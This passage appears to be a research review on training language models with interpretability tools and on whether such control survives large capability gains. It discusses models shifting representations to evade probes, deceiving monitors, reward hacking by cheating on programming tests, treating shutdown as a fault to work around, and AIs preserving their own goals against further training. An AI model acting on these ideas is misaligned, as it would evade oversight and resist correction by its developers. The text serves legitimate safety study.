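1. A stronger model with web search labels claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the researchers train probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations.
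2. When a probe flags a claim in a new answer, the copy of Gemma in training chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A frozen copy of Gemma processes the response, and another probe reads the frozen copy's activations to estimate whether the response dealt with the error properly.
4. Reinforcement learning uses this estimate as the main part of the reward, along with scores for clarity and relevance.

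The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. This figure includes help from probes that flag errors while the system is in use and choose the best of 32 attempts to fix them. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors without this help. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer, which led the model to make fewer errors in the rest of it, and the remaining 13 came from the errors it fixed or retracted. The trained model made about as many factual claims as the original, so it hadn't just become vaguer.

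Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate using the stronger model as the judge would have cost about $344,000. The stronger model did grade the final results, though, so the evaluation might not reveal any systematic mistakes in its labels. The researchers also checked the labels by hand.

A feature can also correct an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, replace the reward *r* with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 2, and a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 1, the flattering answer's reward falls to 3, while the plain answer's stays at 4.

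To decide what to correct, the researchers looked for features that differed between the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, a public dataset for training models on preferences. These differences predicted most of the variation in how features changed after training (*R*² = 0.9). The researchers also used them to find that some of the data taught models to comply with harmful requests. Of the methods compared, correcting the reward most consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. This held in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left inoculation prompting out of this comparison because they couldn't get consistent improvements from it.

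Narrow traits were harder to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, others, such as tables and emojis, usually changed too. They also targeted four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in answers about physics. The best correction reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for made-up links to sensitive resources. Developers who try to reduce one kind of dishonesty might similarly find that the model's tact or caution changes too.

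### Could training ruin the signal?

Developers hope to use interpretability to check whether a model that behaves well does so for the right reasons. If they also train on what their tools detect, the model might learn to pass the check instead. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Benson (2026) asked whether any current method adequately prevents a model from developing harmful behaviour that nobody can detect.

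Penalising a probe's output during training can fail to remove the behaviour the probe detects. Suppose a linear probe scores a model's activations along one direction, and gradient descent adjusts the model to lower that score. Training could remove the behaviour, or it could keep the behaviour and shift its representation to a direction the probe doesn't read. Both changes lower the penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

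Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this approach fail, but replies that some methods don't reward the model for changing what the probe reads. In the hallucination experiment, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but it has fewer ways to fool the probe. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting don't include a probe's score in the loss.

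Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes still worked after 360 steps of training by running them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The system corrected or retracted essentially the same share of errors. This is good evidence for Goodfire's reply, but the researchers say more training could change the result. Hallucination may also be an easy case, because the model could earn a high reward honestly by admitting an error. A model that could earn more by deceiving people would have more to gain from text that misled the probe.

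The evidence on steering is less reassuring. Grant and colleagues used steering while training a model on malicious data. Afterwards, its activations were 7.0 units lower along the "evil" vector than the original model's. But steering only partly protected the model on the most malicious data, where its evil score was about 33. A monitor that relied on the vector might therefore have rated this model less malicious than the original. Nobody had rewarded the model for a low reading, so avoiding such rewards doesn't guarantee that a reading stays accurate.

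Bhalla and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried to strengthen refusals. They steered the model while it trained on preferred answers, and afterwards their refusal vector had less influence on its behaviour. Calculating a new vector from the trained model only partly solved this. They think the data were teaching the model to comply, so training favoured changes that counteracted the steering. When they instead steered the model towards the unwanted behaviour on the rejected answers, the vector kept more of its influence.

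Goodfire also proposes that developers use tools that need little compute during training and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final check. This could catch a model that had adapted to only one kind of tool. But the most successful current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so the same change in a model might make several of them give wrong results. Goodfire acknowledges that this limits how independent the final check can be.

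Goodfire's business is interpretability, and its researchers contributed to most of the experiments on this question, so independent tests would be especially useful. One team could train a model to hide a harmful behaviour, use internal features to train the behaviour away, and then ask a second team to look for it with different tools. The first team would know what it had planted, so it could tell whether the behaviour was gone or the tools had stopped detecting it.

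## Would this control survive a large gain in capability?

Suppose developers have installed the circuits they wanted by choosing data, routing gradients or steering with internal features. The model behaves as they intended, they know which components are responsible, and the model then becomes far more capable.

The developers could lose control in four ways. Further training could build a structure that competes with the installed one. The installed goal could take on a new meaning as the model's concepts change. The model could do most of its learning in notes and memory, outside its weights. Or it could reflect on its own motives and revise them.

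### Further training builds a competitor

An installed circuit can lose its influence without changing. Suppose a model chooses between an honest answer and a shortcut by adding up points from its circuits. The installed circuit gives the honest answer 2 points, and the shortcut starts with 0. Developers then train the model on tasks where the shortcut earns more reward, and each round adds 0.1 points to the shortcut. After 21 rounds the shortcut has 2.1 points and the model chooses it, but a monitor that reads only the installed circuit shows no change.

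When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention in small models, the models developed another strategy. The gradual takeover by goal-pursuing parts that *Sharp Left Turn* describes would be a larger version of this shift.

This is probably the easiest of the four failures to manage, because developers run the training. They can keep using routing masks, steering vectors or chosen data at every stage, and avoid rewarding shortcuts they can detect.

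### The goal takes on a new meaning

A circuit can also keep its influence but come to favour the wrong thing. When a system develops a more detailed picture of the world, the simple substitute it learned for a goal may no longer match the goal. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the CoinRun repeat, explains this in an email that Soares quotes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits* (2022).

One of the system's old categories may split into several new ones. For example, a model might start with a single category for plans that the user approves. Later, it can distinguish plans approved by a user who understands them from plans approved because the model worked out what to say to the user. The installed circuit favoured the old category, but it doesn't determine which of the new ones to favour.

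Armstrong proposes that an AI's reward function should update whenever its model of the world does. His group tested a simple version with pictures of faces that had words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always agreed. The unlabelled ones included conflicts, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The algorithm had to detect that either the expression or the word could explain the labels, and refer the conflicting pictures to a person. Soares thinks this work is worth doing, but says it doesn't show how to make a highly capable AI pursue a chosen concept in the first place.

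Some goals should survive a change in an AI's concepts better than others. Soares compares an AI that makes diamonds with one that tells the truth. A diamond is fairly easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Telling the truth depends on what the listener believes, and on which translations of the AI's unfamiliar concepts into human ones count as manipulation. He thinks nobody knows how to make even the diamond-making goal survive. Developers most want honesty and openness to correction, which are closer to truth-telling than to making diamonds.

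Developers could try to follow the changes with interpretability tools. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. Researchers might decode the visual cortex of early mammals and keep up as far as the primates, then find that their tools were little help with abstract mathematics. For interpretability to solve the whole problem, he thinks, three things would have to be true:

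- The tools still work on difficult concepts after the transition.
- The AI's design makes it easy to aim at a concept people choose.
- The tools give people a deep enough understanding to do the aiming.

Soares is sceptical of all three, though he strongly supports the research. His comparison is most worrying if concepts change abruptly, because researchers can update their tools with each new model if the change is gradual. Goodfire's hallucination probes still worked after some further training, but that was a very small change compared with the one he has in mind.

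### Learning moves outside the weights

Soares also answers an objection from an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he warns that it may misrepresent Hebbar. The objection is that every training step that makes an AI more capable can also teach it a little about what people value, so with a perfect objective, developers could train until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that this assumes all the capability gains come from training. If most of them come from elsewhere, as human abilities came from culture and textbooks, developers may be unable to correct bad behaviour quickly by training against it.

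In this case, the installed circuit is still in the weights, but its inputs have changed. Suppose a circuit makes the model accept shutdown when an operator asks for it. If the model's notes describe the same shutdown as a fault to work around, the circuit may never activate. Notes could also restore knowledge that developers removed. Gradient routing lets developers delete the region of the network that holds knowledge of virology, but a capable model could read a virology textbook and write itself a summary.

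Notes have a great advantage over weights because people can read and delete them. This failure is therefore easier to detect than a change in concepts, at least until the notes become too long to check or the model starts using a private shorthand.

### Reflection changes the motives

Soares links capable thinking to self-reflection in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a series of essays on AI risk. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary.

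They discussed a hypothetical training method that Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed relatively safe. Developers pretrain a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, then use around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, Alice. Both agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but they disagree about what the model would learn.

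On Soares's account, the model first learns simple facts about Alice, such as her favourite colour or that she examines one neuron after another. But once Alice has decoded every neuron in a network, she has to work out how they fit together, and she has no set plan for doing so. A model that had learned only her simple habits might decode the first neuron again. To predict her well, it needs habits that help with almost any goal, such as gaining a broad understanding, removing obstacles, and checking what it is trying to do and why.

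Soares thinks these habits are dangerous, especially the last one. A researcher who asks how her work serves her main aim may reconsider the aim itself and realise that she cares about only part of it. An AI could change its aims in the same way, without editing its own code.

He also expects Alice's restraint to be harder to learn than her research skills. Alice wouldn't murder someone for research money, but neither would a person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a bad plan for almost anyone in her position. Her behaviour fits many motives, so the model could predict it well without learning her real ones.

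Karnofsky has two main replies. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI avoid obviously dangerous acts, such as releasing a bioweapon, because this is a much lower standard than wanting everything people want. His second reply, which he regards as possibly the more important, is that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. If research required as much reflection as Soares believes, Karnofsky would find it much less plausible that the AI's restraint would hold.

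Soares was about 85% confident in his view. His confidence came largely from imagining an argument in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong, an opponent names training data that would have prevented it, and he looks for another way it could go wrong. He admitted that this game is invented and hard to judge. Karnofsky thought that someone who had studied the question in more detail might reasonably reach 70%, but he wasn't convinced that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed he had. Karnofsky was also very unsure of his own judgement, and accepted that Soares had described a plausible way for alignment to be very hard.

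Karnofsky said Soares should move towards his view if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributors to serious alignment papers while still showing little reflection. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares doubted that this evidence would be clear, because he thinks much of the alignment work that others value is hopeless.

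In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the researchers rejected the AI agents' results. The agents looked a little like the model that decodes the first neuron again, but the test covered only two research questions, and better agents might succeed without becoming more reflective.

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how reflection might begin in ordinary work. An agent finishes a subgoal, asks what it was for, and traces it back to the user's request. Usually it then hands over the result, but it could ask the same question about the request and find that it doesn't know why it follows users' goals. A reader of the *Discussion with Nate Soares* adds that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would tend to find loopholes exactly where its goal differs from the intended one, but gives the argument much less weight than Soares does.

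Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports Karnofsky's lower standard. Carlsmith argues that safety depends mainly on an AI rejecting opportunities to go rogue, and that the AI doesn't need to share people's long-term aims. In his view, its motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

Such a motive may be easier to install but harder to pass on. A participant in the discussion of *Foom and doom 2* points out that an AI that wants more human lives will build successors that want the same, while an AI that only objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build successors that share its objection. Building a successor is much like modifying oneself, so developers might also have to install an objection to creating systems that lack this restraint.

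### Letting the model protect its own goals

Krakovna and her colleagues, who divided the sharp left turn into separate claims, proposed a plan for surviving it. Developers find a model with good goals before the transition, and the model then preserves those goals itself. The model also needs situational awareness so that it can reason about its goals, but it should gain this only after the goals are good. A model that understands its situation while it has unwanted goals has a reason to hide them. Developers would therefore search as follows:

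| What developers find | What they do |
|---|---|
| Unwanted goals or early signs of deception | Restart the search |
| Situational awareness without goals | Restart the search |
| An approaching jump in capability in a model without good goals | Restart the search |
| Good goals without situational awareness | Train the model to understand its situation |

Methods for controlling circuits could help with this search. The plan also partly answers Soares's worry about interpretability, because the tools only have to work before the transition. After that, developers rely on the model to protect its own goals, which it has a reason to do because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve them.

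The model also has to be able to protect its goals. Krakovna and colleagues think this ability could arrive before advanced planning does. Many people who aren't good planners can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might make them gamblers. Similarly, if a model foresaw that new ways of thinking would damage its goals, it could avoid them. But it might miss subtle changes, or not understand people well enough to know what it should preserve. And the plan fails if the ability to reflect on goals arrives only with the rest of the model's new capabilities.

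The search could also fail if good models are rare. Suppose 1% of candidate models have good goals, and the developers' tests pass all of these along with 5% of the others. Only about 17% of the models that pass will have good goals. To raise that share to 90%, the tests would have to reject all but about one in 900 of the bad models.

A reader objected that the plan addresses the wrong danger. The reader expects the system to keep its old goals, but thinks that pursuing them will stop producing what people want, because that was never the best way to achieve those goals. Krakovna replied that generalising a goal correctly is part of preserving it, and that a model which really wanted to help people would ask for feedback when its concepts changed. Another reply, apparently from one of her colleagues, conceded that the plan avoids the problem by assuming good goals from the start. Krakovna's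 answer works only if the model's wish to help is sound enough for it to know when to ask.

Thane Ruthenis made a similar case in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022). He argues that a sufficiently safe goal would last forever once developers had installed it, but that training on outputs alone won't install one. He thinks interpretability or direct editing of the network offers the best chance of doing so. He also regards the sharp left turn as helpful, because developers would only have to align a system slightly more capable than people, which could then protect its own goal from further training.

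His evidence is that human values survived the rise of civilisation. One reader replied that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment, and that anyone who counts only the values that lasted is deciding which values matter after seeing which survived. Another reader thought most such differences concern how to achieve shared aims such as safety and prosperity. Ruthenis later said he no longer held the claim as strongly. The dispute doesn't affect his argument about an AI's incentives, but it weakens the human example as evidence that the AI would succeed.

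### Byrnes's three grounds for optimism

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes considers three reasons to think that an AI's good motives could survive autonomous learning.

If people take part in every discovery, they can say what they want whenever a new option appears. Byrnes accepts that people used AI this way in early 2025, but doubts that it will last. He also warns against relying on AI to automate alignment research first. AI tools might make researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require the autonomous systems that the research is supposed to make safe.

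**Good motives persist.** An AI might use its ability to learn only for its task, such as designing a protein or choosing a site for a factory. It would look for creative ways to do the task, but not to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks how developers would ensure this. He isn't sure Soares is right about reflection, and says this step seems neither safe by default nor hopeless.

He also doubts that obedient AI would be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of leaks, so an AI that did what governments wanted might help with that research. An AI that persuaded them to stop would need good judgement of its own, which it couldn't get just by learning their preferences.

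Unlike Ev, the designer in Byrnes's story, AI developers might be able to identify a concept inside a model and make it the model's explicit goal. Control over circuits would be most useful for this. But Byrnes says only that such ideas are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive unlimited rounds of discovery without correction, and there is no historical example of anyone fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal.

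Byrnes's standard is much harder to meet because the goal must survive without correction. Suppose each round of discovery has an independent 1% chance of damaging the goal. After 100 rounds, the goal has about a 37% chance of being intact. If people detected and repaired nine in ten failures, the chance would be about 90%. In practice, the failures probably wouldn't be independent, and a damaged goal might lead the AI to hide the damage. Still, a method that fails Byrnes's standard could be good enough for a system that people continue to check.

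### An experiment to test persistence

Researchers could test persistence by installing a structure, raising the model's capability by a different route, and then measuring both behaviour and structure again. Cheating on programming problems would be a suitable behaviour, because models do it in training and researchers can often check for it exactly. The experiment would have four stages:

1. **Install.** Make cheating rare by gradient routing in one group of models, by preventative steering in another, by choosing data in a third, and by ordinary training on honest answers in a fourth. Adjust the methods until all the groups cheat equally rarely, and train several models in each, because results can vary a lot between runs.
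2. **Locate.** Switch components off, singly and in groups, to find which ones affect how often each model cheats.
3. **Raise capability.** Give some copies reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no alignment data. Freeze the weights of others and give them tools, a notebook and several weeks of work. Give a third set extra training on easy material, to separate the effect of more training from the effect of more capability.
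4. **Measure again.** Use problems that the original models couldn't solve, with ways of cheating that they couldn't have carried out. Then repeat the tests on the components.

The combination of results would help to show what had happened:

| | Installed components still affect cheating | Installed components no longer affect cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating is still rare** | The control survived | Something else now prevents cheating |
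| **Cheating is common** | A competitor, a change of meaning or the notes outweighed the control | Training overwrote or bypassed the control |

Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. If a model with frozen weights cheats, researchers can delete its notes and see whether it stops. If an installed component responds to old ways of cheating but not to new ones, the model has probably developed concepts that the component doesn't cover. To test the effect of reflection, researchers could have some copies write regularly about what they are trying to achieve and why, and have others write just as much about technical problems. If only the first group began to cheat, that would be evidence for Soares's account.

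A method that failed after a modest gain in capability would be a poor candidate for use with a much larger one. Success would be harder to interpret, because Soares could reasonably say that the gain was too small. Researchers should repeat the experiment with larger gains, for example until the models could handle tasks two, four and eight times as long. If the cheating rate rose with each step, that would be a warning even if the rate was still low at the last one.
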